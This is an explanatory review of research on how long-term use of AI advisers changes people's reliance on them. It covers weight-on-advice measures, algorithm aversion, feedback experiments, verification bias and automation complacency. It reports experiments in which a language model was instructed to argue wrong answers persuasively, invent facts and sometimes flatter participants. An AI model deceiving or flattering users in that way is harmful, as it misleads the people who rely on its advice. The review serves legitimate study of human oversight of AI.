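# Does long use of AI advisers make people more resistant to their influence or more reliant on them?

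## How familiarity, reliance and resistance are measured

An AI adviser is any system whose output a person may follow or reject. The term covers a hospital's diagnostic aid, a chatbot, a film recommender, and a coding agent that proposes its next step and waits for approval. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% used AI chatbots, up from roughly a third in 2024, and that 40% thought AI would make society worse. Many people now consult the same adviser for months, but most experiments on how strongly AI advice influences people last only minutes, often with an adviser the participant has never used before.

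*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that long use could change an AI adviser's influence. People may learn the adviser's faults, in which case short experiments overstate its real influence, because they give participants no chance to learn. Or people may get into the habit of following it. They may come to trust it because it proved accurate in some area, or because they have grown attached to it, and then short experiments understate its influence. Both could happen to the same person, who might learn to distrust a chatbot's arithmetic but stop checking its answers about history.

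### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Trust is what a person believes or says about an adviser, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that either can be high when the other is low. People may have to rely on a system they trust little, or may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about its source.

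Studies differ on how closely people's stated trust matches their reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked participants to rate their trust in a simulated assistant after each of 30 problems. The higher the rating, the more often people switched to the assistant's answer when they next disagreed with it, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. Those correlations compare averages at each trust level, so the link looks stronger than it would in one person's decisions. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and its use of context, and with each version 38–44% of participants reversed an approval after talking to it. Of the kinds of trust in that analysis, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, and only modestly.

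The difference between trust and reliance matters more over longer periods. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation accepted at Eindhoven in December 2025, combined laboratory experiments with interviews of logistics staff who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years. It concludes that trust and reliance are related but change differently over time.

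Susceptibility to persuasion is a separate quantity, defined as how far an adviser's arguments shift a belief or a choice. Researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them talk to a large language model (the kind of text-trained system behind today's chatbots) that has been instructed to change their minds, and ask again. Often there is no correct answer to check against. One of these quantities can fall without the others falling. For example, a user who catches a chatbot inventing references might say in a survey that she trusts it less, but keep pasting its summaries into her reports because checking them would take an hour. She might also still find its case for a new tax convincing, since she can weigh the argument without trusting the chatbot.

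### Weight on advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance directly. A participant makes an estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and gives a final answer. The weight on advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant travels:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice 140 and the final estimate 130, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it outright scores 1.

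Measuring the influence of advice requires a first estimate. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a participant whose final answer is close to a model's prediction may have moved a long way to get there or may have started nearby, and the advice had much influence only in the first case. The formula can also give scores outside the range 0 to 1. A participant who moves from 100 to 90 after seeing advice of 140 scores −0.25, and one who moves from 100 to 103 after seeing advice of 101 scores 3. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined.

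*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. Advisers who seemed poor therefore still had about two-thirds as much influence as those who seemed good.

Such averages can hide what individuals do. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies and found that people often either keep their own number or adopt the adviser's outright. Compromise was the most common response, but in some studies refusing the advice was more common. If the average weight on advice fell from 0.5 to 0.4 over a year of use, every user might have become slightly warier, or a fifth of those who used to adopt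 the advice outright might have started rejecting it.

The measure also doesn't capture whether people ask for advice in the first place. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) treats the chance of consulting an assistant and the weight given to its answer as separate quantities. In its forecasting game with 69 participants, some players never sought the assistant's advice when getting it took an extra step. If a long-term user came to consult an adviser half as often but follow it twice as closely, a study that recorded only the weight would report growing influence.

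### Distrust and discernment

In many decisions, people can only accept or reject the advice, as when a doctor considers a suggested diagnosis. Researchers usually measure reliance in these cases by error rates. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that was right.

Raees and Papangelis describe two ways that studies count over-reliance. The older one counts every case where a person's final answer matches the system's wrong answer, even if the person chose that answer before seeing any advice. The newer one includes only cases where the person and the system first disagreed, and counts over-reliance when a person who started out right switches to the system's wrong answer. The older count will be higher wherever people and machines tend to make the same mistakes, so a rise in it could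 simply mean that the tasks got harder.

Resistance needs the same care, because a person can become harder to influence in two ways. Suppose a user initially accepts 90% of an adviser's correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. If after some months she accepts 70% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong, she shows general distrust, because she discounts all advice. If she still accepts 90% of the correct advice but only 30% of the wrong, she shows discernment, which means accepting good advice more often than bad. The figures below assume an adviser that is right 80 times in 100.

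| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| After general distrust | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| After a gain in discernment | 72 | 6 | 78 |

The distrustful user rejected 16 pieces of good advice to avoid 4 bad ones, yet she looks more successful when judged by total acceptance. Her distrust helps only if following one bad piece does more than four times as much harm as following a good one does good, as it does in some jobs. If the adviser were right only 20 times in 100, she would instead reject 4 good pieces to avoid 16 bad ones, and blanket distrust would serve her well. Only the gain in discernment is clearly an improvement however accurate the adviser is.

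An acceptance rate alone therefore cannot show whether people are using good judgement. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that measuring calibration, the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is, requires evidence about the system as well as about its use. Irlenbusch adds that some people refuse advice on principle, for example because they want a human to make the decision, and not because they misjudge its accuracy.

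### Four kinds of evidence

Repeated trials in one sitting give researchers the most control. They know the right answers and can decide how often the adviser errs, as Jones and colleagues did when they gave people five conversations with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. By assigning people to these accuracy levels at random, they can attribute differences in reliance to the adviser's accuracy. But an hour is too short for people to form a working habit, become bored or lose a skill. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) criticizes the gap between short-term evidence and long-term claims, noting that most tests of ways to curb over-reliance take place within a single session.

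Some randomised trials last days or weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026) tested the effects of personalised chatbots over five daily sessions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) ran for three weeks and 12 sessions, with a control group that used no AI. A trial needs such a group to measure the effect of regular use, because comparing two chatbots can show only that one changes people more than the other.

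Survey panels question the same people more than once and can follow them through ordinary life. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), staff at a US state transport department answered 16 questions before they received Microsoft's Copilot assistant and again in week 8. A panel with more than two waves, such as a six-wave one in the United States, can also show whether change is steady or levels off. The weakness of panels is that they mostly record what people say, not what they do. Question wording can also change between waves. The department's staff first rated what they expected of Copilot and later what they had experienced, so part of any change in their answers may come from the different wording.

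Usage logs record behaviour on a very large scale, and analysts can sort them by how long or over how many sessions someone has used a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) did this for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. These changes could reflect more reliance or more vigilance. Anthropic interprets them as a change in oversight style, with people approving less in advance and stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation fits the logs, but these rates do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or what they let through. The sample included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so nobody in it had much more than five months'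 experience, and anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time was a very heavy user.

### Why long-term users differ from new ones

Users can appear to grow more reliant on an adviser simply because disappointed users leave. Suppose that 50 users accept 80% of an adviser's suggestions and another 50 accept 40%, for an average of 60%. If 40 of the less reliant users quit and everyone else behaves as before, the average rises to 73%.

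Real usage logs show this kind of selection. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that people whose early messages to a chatbot were more varied went on using it for longer, so long-term users differed from other users from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. Users as a group moved towards more complex tasks, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier adopters. The complexity of individual users' messages rose by only 6–10%, roughly a third of the shift in the whole population. The study measured what people asked and how they wrote, and reliance may change differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which finds that longer-term users of its Claude chatbot attempt higher-value tasks and succeed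 more often, and interprets this as learning.

Experiments and panels also lose participants. *Tailored to you* retained 999 of its 1,107 participants, with no detectable difference in drop-out between conditions. In the three-week sycophancy trial, 15.7% of the chatbot users and 10% of the control group dropped out, a difference that was not statistically significant. Similar drop-out rates reduce the concern about bias but don't remove it, because one condition could still lose its sceptics and another its enthusiasts. Drop-out was much higher over a year in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which began with 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversing with invented characters, and received follow-up responses from 439 (37.1%). Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The analysis included them, with their use set to zero, and applied a Heckman correction, a statistical method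 that estimates who was likely to return and adjusts the results, so its accuracy depends on that estimate.

Novelty can also distort the results of short trials. In the first week people try things out, and a chatbot may impress or irritate them in ways that fade. Researchers who stop after five days can mistake the end of curiosity for a lasting change of attitude.

The adviser also changes over time. A person who has used one for 12 months by December 2026 has also lived through 12 months of news about AI and several replacements of the underlying model. If she accepts more advice than she used to, she may have formed a habit, or the advice may have got better. Following the same person can't separate the effects of length of use, calendar time and model version, because all three change together. Comparing new and old users on the same day, with the same model, removes the effects of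 calendar time and model version but brings back the difference between early and late adopters. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found such differences in a year of traffic. Newer groups of users typically sent longer prompts than earlier ones, although the mix of models changed too. Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty with Claude Code, whose user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 while the company was improving the product daily. An experimenter can keep the model fixed, but will then be studying a system that users outside the laboratory will soon have stopped using.

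Few studies of any design last more than a year. The Character.AI panel is long for this field, with an average of 362.5 days between its two surveys. In the Eindhoven dissertation, logistics staff with several years' experience were interviewed about it in retrospect, but there are no measurements from their first weeks for comparison.

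## What people learn from an adviser's successes and errors

Psychologists studied how people react to a machine's record long before chatbots existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better, but experts who heard about such results were sceptical. Researchers later began to study algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better.

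### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) linked this preference to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and used details from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for the next ten students.

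Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in this task, and 90–97% more in another, which involved ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model forecast more accurately than the human. In three of the four studies that made the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

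Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, which was not a statistically significant difference. Many people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. The pattern also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so pride can't be the whole explanation.

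These experiments could not show whether the reaction lasts, because participants chose only once. Their choice applied to all later forecasts and they received no further feedback, so someone who abandoned the model after 15 examples had no chance to reconsider.

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some participants read that the number came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether two strangers would find each other attractive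 (0.38 against 0.26). This tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm is called algorithm appreciation. The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the attraction result expected people to prefer the human advice.

The two findings are compatible because they describe people at different points in their experience. The participants who showed appreciation had never seen the algorithm get anything wrong. The control groups in the aversion experiments hadn't either, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups chose the model more often than the human. Appreciation also weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, so people may give an algorithm more weight than a stranger but still give their own judgment the most.

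How much people initially value an algorithm's advice is a poor guide to its quality. In *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2024), participants could buy stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. They were willing to pay as much for the algorithm's advice as for the experts' and relied on it heavily, though it performed no better, and they earned less as a result. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao), another stock-forecasting experiment, found that people who had no practice stage relied about equally on good and bad algorithms.

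### Repeated choices with feedback

*Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied more on an imperfect algorithm over time, so seeing errors does not always drive people away. In the study, 143 students predicted 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. Each time, they could make the forecast themselves or leave it to the algorithm, and they earned 50 cents if the forecast was correct, whoever made it. The researchers told them at the start that the algorithm was right 70% of the time. The price history contained no useful pattern, so a student who went by intuition could expect to be right about half the time and earn €10 over the session, while one who always delegated could expect €14.

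The students used the algorithm 25.2% of the time in the first five rounds, 42% in rounds 6 to 10, and 46% in rounds 11 to 15. Use levelled off after about round 20. In the last five of the 40 rounds, they used the algorithm 51.1% of the time, so they still turned it down about half the time despite the evidence that it was the better forecaster.

After each round, the students learned how the price had changed, how much they had earned, and how much they would have earned by always delegating. People rarely see that last figure in ordinary life. The students already knew the algorithm's accuracy, so the feedback probably taught them mostly about their own performance, and Filiz and colleagues attribute the change to a fall in overconfidence. But because every student received both the feedback and the payments, the experiment can't separate their effects from fatigue. By round 30, some students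 may have delegated because it was less work.

These results are more consistent with the aversion experiments than they first appear. Experience can increase or decrease reliance, depending on people's initial preference and whose errors they see. People who initially favoured a model became less willing to use it when they saw its mistakes, while people who initially favoured their own judgement became more willing to delegate when they saw their own mistakes.

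It also matters whether the errors are shrinking. In *Watch Me Improve* (2020), Berger, Adam and colleagues had 452 people forecast the number of calls to a call centre in eight training rounds and then a ninth for money. Some participants saw an adviser's forecasts throughout the training, while others saw them only in the last round. For some of those who trained with the adviser, its average error stayed at around 5.5%, while for others it fell steadily from 12% to 4.5%.

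| Adviser in the final round | Weight on the algorithm's advice | Weight on the human expert's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Familiar, with steady errors | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Familiar, with shrinking errors | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Getting to know an algorithm with steady errors cut its influence by almost half, while a human expert with identical forecasts lost no influence, though the difference between the two was only marginally significant. The improving algorithm kept most of its influence, even though its average error over the eight rounds was 6.3%, higher than the steady algorithm's.

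The weight of 0.40 was reasonable. In a pilot test, people's own forecasts in a similar task were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the adviser with steady errors. When two forecasters are equally accurate, it is sensible to average their forecasts, giving each a weight of 0.5. By that standard, people gave the algorithm too much weight when it was unfamiliar and slightly too little once they knew it.

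People may also use an algorithm more when they are told it improves. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports this effect in five studies with 1,167 participants, where a label described the algorithms as learning. A company can add such a label more easily than it can improve a system, so users still need a way to check whether the system is improving.

Repetition doesn't always change behaviour. TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, an undated summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the highest average payoff, and people mostly kept to their initial decision about delegating in later rounds. A round that paid nothing made them more likely to drop an algorithm only if it tried to guess their own preferences.

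### Judging advisers by how often they win

Even with feedback after every round, people may misjudge which adviser to follow, because the one that is right more often isn't always the one that leaves them better off. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants, who chose repeatedly between lotteries without knowing the odds. In the first study, experienced participants who wrote advice for others tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when its average payoff was worse. The other four studies compared this human advice with advice from algorithms designed to recommend either the option with the highest average payoff or the one that usually won.

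Suppose one option always gives 10 points, while another gives 11 points nine times in ten and loses 10 points the tenth time. Over ten typical rounds, the steady option yields 100 points and the gamble yields 89. An adviser who recommends the gamble will still look right in nine rounds out of ten.

Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser backed the option that usually won, and it made little difference whether that adviser was a human or an algorithm. This experience often reversed their initial preference, though the effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was better most of the time. Experience can therefore erase both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation without improving decisions. The danger is greatest where mistakes are rare and serious, because an adviser can have a long run of small successes before its first large failure.

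### Conversations with assistants that are right or wrong

The advisers in these experiments supplied only a number or a recommendation. A chatbot can also argue, apologise and explain, which might help people judge it or distract them from its record. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would have the smoother surface. Participants got about half the questions right.

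Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a large language model told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed to invent facts. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. For some participants it argued for the correct answer every time, for others half the time, and for others never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of those conversations and disagreed in two, so participants could not judge its accuracy from agreement alone. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed. The table shows how many participants had adopted its answer by the end of that conversation.

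| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each answer | Had always been right | Had been right half the time | Had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | Static AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | Static AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
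| 4 | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first experiment, with 123 students, showed that people can learn from feedback. Over the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, participants' acceptance of its answers rose from 80% to 95% if it was always right and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. But in the final conversation, about a question they had felt very unsure of, 61% still accepted the always-wrong assistant's answer.

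In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure without learning the correct answers. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row.

The researchers had run those experiments at different times, so in the third they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder. In the final conversation, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer when the adviser had a perfect record, and 21% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

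Some participants in the third experiment saw only the AI assistant's answer, given as a hint without any discussion. These hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but feedback on them had a broadly similar effect to feedback on conversations. This suggests that people were mainly learning how often the assistant was right, and that talking to it added further persuasiveness.

The fourth experiment used adults recruited online instead of students, replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, and added human advisers. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, participants sided with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. A perfect record made the AI much more persuasive but made no significant difference for the humans. However, the human advisers were other participants, who had to defend whatever answer they were assigned. They wrote much shorter messages than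 the AI and sometimes supported a true answer with an invented reason, such as that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. A perfect record might have made more difference for a knowledgeable friend.

#### High reliance from the start

In the fourth experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants in their first conversation, before it had any track record, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, the AI's rate was 90%, but the planned test found no significant rise. In the second experiment, where participants learned of no errors, reliance stayed high throughout. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting these assistants, rather than building up trust over time, and lose that trust when they see evidence of error.

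The case for "lost, not gained" is slightly weaker than that summary implies. The 83% came largely from conversations in which the AI was defending the truth, but in the final conversation it did so only half the time. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%, while being right only half the time lowered it from 74% to 55%. The size and certainty of the gain depended on the comparison they used. A good record may therefore help, but there was little room for it to help much.

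#### Noticing errors without learning from them

Participants who received no feedback could partly distinguish true claims from false ones. In the third experiment's opening conversations, when the AI argued against their view, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But after resisting an assistant on one question, they were just as ready to believe it on the next. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Earlier studies had found that people can sometimes recognise a bad adviser without feedback, for example because it offers an absurd number or disagrees with things they know. Those cues were scarcer here because there were only two possible answers and the AI could explain away implausible ones.

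Participants' stated opinions also changed more than their behavior. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still followed it. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model which answers to defend. A user who mistakes deception for error may expect the next answer to be better.

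People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but were no harder to talk out of them. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant. The AI was more persuasive when its opening message included flattery, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused the effect.

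Nobody in these experiments earned money for correct answers, and the first three experiments used undergraduates at a single university. The conversations were short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, and took place in a single sitting. The models also abandoned their assigned position in 0.8% of first conversations and 9% of fifth ones, which explains a small part of any drop in persuasion in later conversations.

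### How far should four errors move someone?

A simple model helps to separate poor learning from reasonable caution. Suppose a person keeps a mental tally of an adviser's right and wrong answers, and starts with some imaginary ones that stand for her expectations. Statisticians write this as Beta(a, b), where a is the number of right answers in the tally and b the number of wrong ones. Her estimate of the adviser's accuracy is the average of this distribution:

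estimated accuracy = a / (a + b)

Each answer she can verify adds one to a if it is right or to b if it is wrong. Someone who begins with Beta(8, 2) expects the adviser to be right 80% of the time and holds that view fairly firmly, as if she had already seen ten answers. Someone who begins with Beta(2, 2) expects 50% and would revise that estimate more readily.

| After four more answers | Starting from Beta(8, 2) | Starting from Beta(2, 2) |
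|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Four right | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Two right, two wrong | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Four wrong | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Four answers, no feedback | 0.80 | 0.50 |

After four straight errors, the confident user still believes that the adviser is right more often than not (8/14, or 0.57). The uncertain user's estimate falls to 2/8, or 0.25, so on a two-option question she would do better to take the opposite of its advice. Without feedback, neither user's tally changes, however many answers the adviser gives.

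The first column also reproduces the pattern that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Four successes raise the estimate by 0.06, while four failures lower it by 0.23. This can happen without any special intolerance of machines, because people who already expect an adviser to be right learn much more from an error than from a correct answer.

The same arithmetic makes some of the results of Jones and colleagues look more reasonable and others less so. In their first experiment, participants rated their confidence on the final question at about 21%. If 0% means a pure guess and 100% means certainty, as the researchers' own baseline assumes, a participant with that confidence thinks her answer has about a 60% chance of being right. If an adviser she considers 80% accurate disagrees, that chance falls to 27%, and she should switch. If she considers the adviser only 57% accurate, it falls to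 53%, so her answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. It therefore isn't very surprising that 61% of participants followed an assistant after seeing it fail four times.

Participants' deference in the third experiment is harder to justify. A participant who was 95% confident on that scale gave her answer about a 97.5% chance of being right. Disagreement from an adviser with an expected accuracy of 80% should lower this to 91%, so she should keep her answer. Of the participants who received no feedback, 16–19% abandoned their answer after a bare hint, but 38–48% did so after a conversation. These participants never learned how accurate the assistant had been, so its record can't explain the difference. Its arguments must explain much of it. Participants did have some reason to doubt themselves, because across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least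 90% confidence were wrong.

People consider the order of an adviser's successes and errors, which a tally of this kind ignores. In the call-centre experiment, Berger and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to an algorithm whose errors were shrinking than to one with a better average. This is sensible when an adviser can change. A chatbot's old mistakes may have come from a model that the company has since replaced, and a user who counts them in full will be too suspicious of the new one. She will be too trusting if she counts old successes in full and the new model is worse at her task.

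### Recovery after errors

Regaining trust takes longer than losing it, even in the simple model. After four errors, the confident user's tally is Beta(8, 6). To return to an estimate of 0.80, she has to see 16 correct answers in a row, since (8 + 16) / (14 + 16) = 0.80. At that estimate, it takes four correct answers to offset each error.

An adviser's confident errors do more damage. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people an AI system's stated confidence in its answers and had them bet on whether the answers were correct. A few answers with misleading confidence reduced both the players' trust and their success in the game, and recovery was very slow. Confident wrong answers and low-confidence correct ones both did harm, in different ways.

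It is partly reasonable to react more strongly to an adviser's error when the adviser was confident. If it says it is 60% sure, it should be wrong 40 times in 100, so the user learns little from a single error. If it says it is 95% sure, it should be wrong only 5 times in 100, which makes an error one-eighth as likely. When such an error happens, the user learns that the answer was wrong and also how far to trust the adviser's stated confidence, which affects how she reads all of its later answers.

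People also have to keep using an adviser to regain trust in it after early errors. Participants in the call-centre experiment came to trust the improving algorithm partly because they had to watch all eight training rounds, including the early ones, when its errors were largest. Outside a laboratory, someone who gets a 12% error on the first day can stop using the program. She then won't see any later improvement, so her opinion will still be based on the early errors.

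### When the truth appears only in some cases

People often find out whether an adviser was right only if they act, so their feedback is partial. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analysed this situation mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*. Their decision maker supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She tries to make the best decision for each patient and updates her opinion of the machine as results come in. But she learns whether the machine's recommendation was correct only if she orders the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

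Imagine a doctor who disagrees with the machine about 100 patients and follows her own judgement every time. In 50 cases she orders a biopsy that the machine recommended against, and the results show that the machine was right in 30 of them. In the other 50 she doesn't order a biopsy that the machine recommended, so she has no result to check. Suppose that the machine was right in 45 of those. It was then right in 75% of all the disagreements, but only 60% of the ones she can check.

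A careful doctor may realise that her evidence is incomplete and still have no way to get the missing results. De Véricourt and Gurkan identify conditions in which the decision maker never settles whether the machine is better than she is, and keeps consulting it and regularly overruling it however many cases she sees. In other conditions, she may come to believe wrongly that the machine is better. In both situations, long experience fails to correct her because her decisions determine which evidence she collects.

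The same gap exists wherever choosing one option prevents people from seeing the outcome of another. A credit analyst who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a person who follows a chatbot's advice to turn down a job won't learn how the job would have gone. Hospitals and lenders can narrow the gap by checking a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unverified, though a biopsy or a risky loan is an expensive way to gather information. In many other tasks, people could look up the answer, and they miss the feedback only because they stop checking, a habit known as automation complacency.

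## Why people stop checking an adviser that is usually right

Automation complacency tends to develop when a system is usually right. Much of the early research on it concerned cockpits and control rooms, where one person supervises several machines at once. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of that research, mentions the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

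### How checking declines

An accounts clerk who uses an AI adviser to read invoices and enter the amounts might compare every entry with its invoice in the first week. If they all match, comparing starts to feel like wasted effort, and she may begin to check only the large amounts, then only a few entries a day. If the adviser later misreads an invoice she doesn't check, and the supplier doesn't report the overpayment, she will go on believing that the adviser has made no mistakes.

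Because a missed error looks just like a correct answer, the clerk has no reason to start checking again. Suppose her mental tally of the adviser's record starts at eight right answers and two wrong ones, or 80%. Entries she doesn't check should leave the tally unchanged. But if she counts 100 of them as correct because nobody complained, it rises to 108 right out of 110, or 98%, even if 15 of the 100 were wrong.

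A user may learn less than she thinks from checking an adviser's answers. An adviser that errs 5% of the time will get 20 answers in a row right 36% of the time, so finding no errors in 20 answers doesn't rule out an error rate of one in 20.

The clerk may look at fewer invoices because she has decided her time is better spent elsewhere, which could be a good decision. Or she may still look at every invoice but no longer take in what she sees. That would be habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus repeated without consequence. It is involuntary, so she can't stop it just by deciding to.

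### Experiments on monitoring

In the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied how people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, parts of which they could control by hand or leave to three automatic controllers. When a controller developed a fault, the effect on operators' trust was spread over several trials. A statistical model based on trust, confidence in their own manual control and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers.

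Lee's fourth experiment recorded what information the operators looked at. They monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it makes operators more likely to miss a new fault in a controller they trust.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch faults that an automated system misses. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions and left them to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

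After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. In a second experiment, where monitoring the automation was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether its reliability was constant or varied.

Complacency can therefore set in within half an hour. The second experiment shows that these people could spot the failures, but when they were busy they focused on the tasks they had to do by hand. A good record can't be the whole explanation, because the constant-reliability group included people whose automation was poor throughout. Predictability also seems to matter, perhaps because a system that keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking.

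Occasionally handing the task back to the person also reduces complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established finding and reproduces it with a computer model built from simple connected units. The model also reproduces the effects of varying reliability and of task complexity. A fairly simple mechanism could therefore produce complacency, though in people it may have other causes.

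In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which fits the 1993 results. Expertise may help someone recognise a fault, but only if she checks for one. Practice with a system that rarely fails also gives her few failures to learn from.

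### When skipping the check makes sense

Calling people complacent implies that they should have been checking, which isn't always true. In 2009, Alberdi et al. argued that people's errors with automation may come from how they make decisions under uncertainty, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation. How someone uses a computer's help depends on the case, the person's skills and the computer's design.

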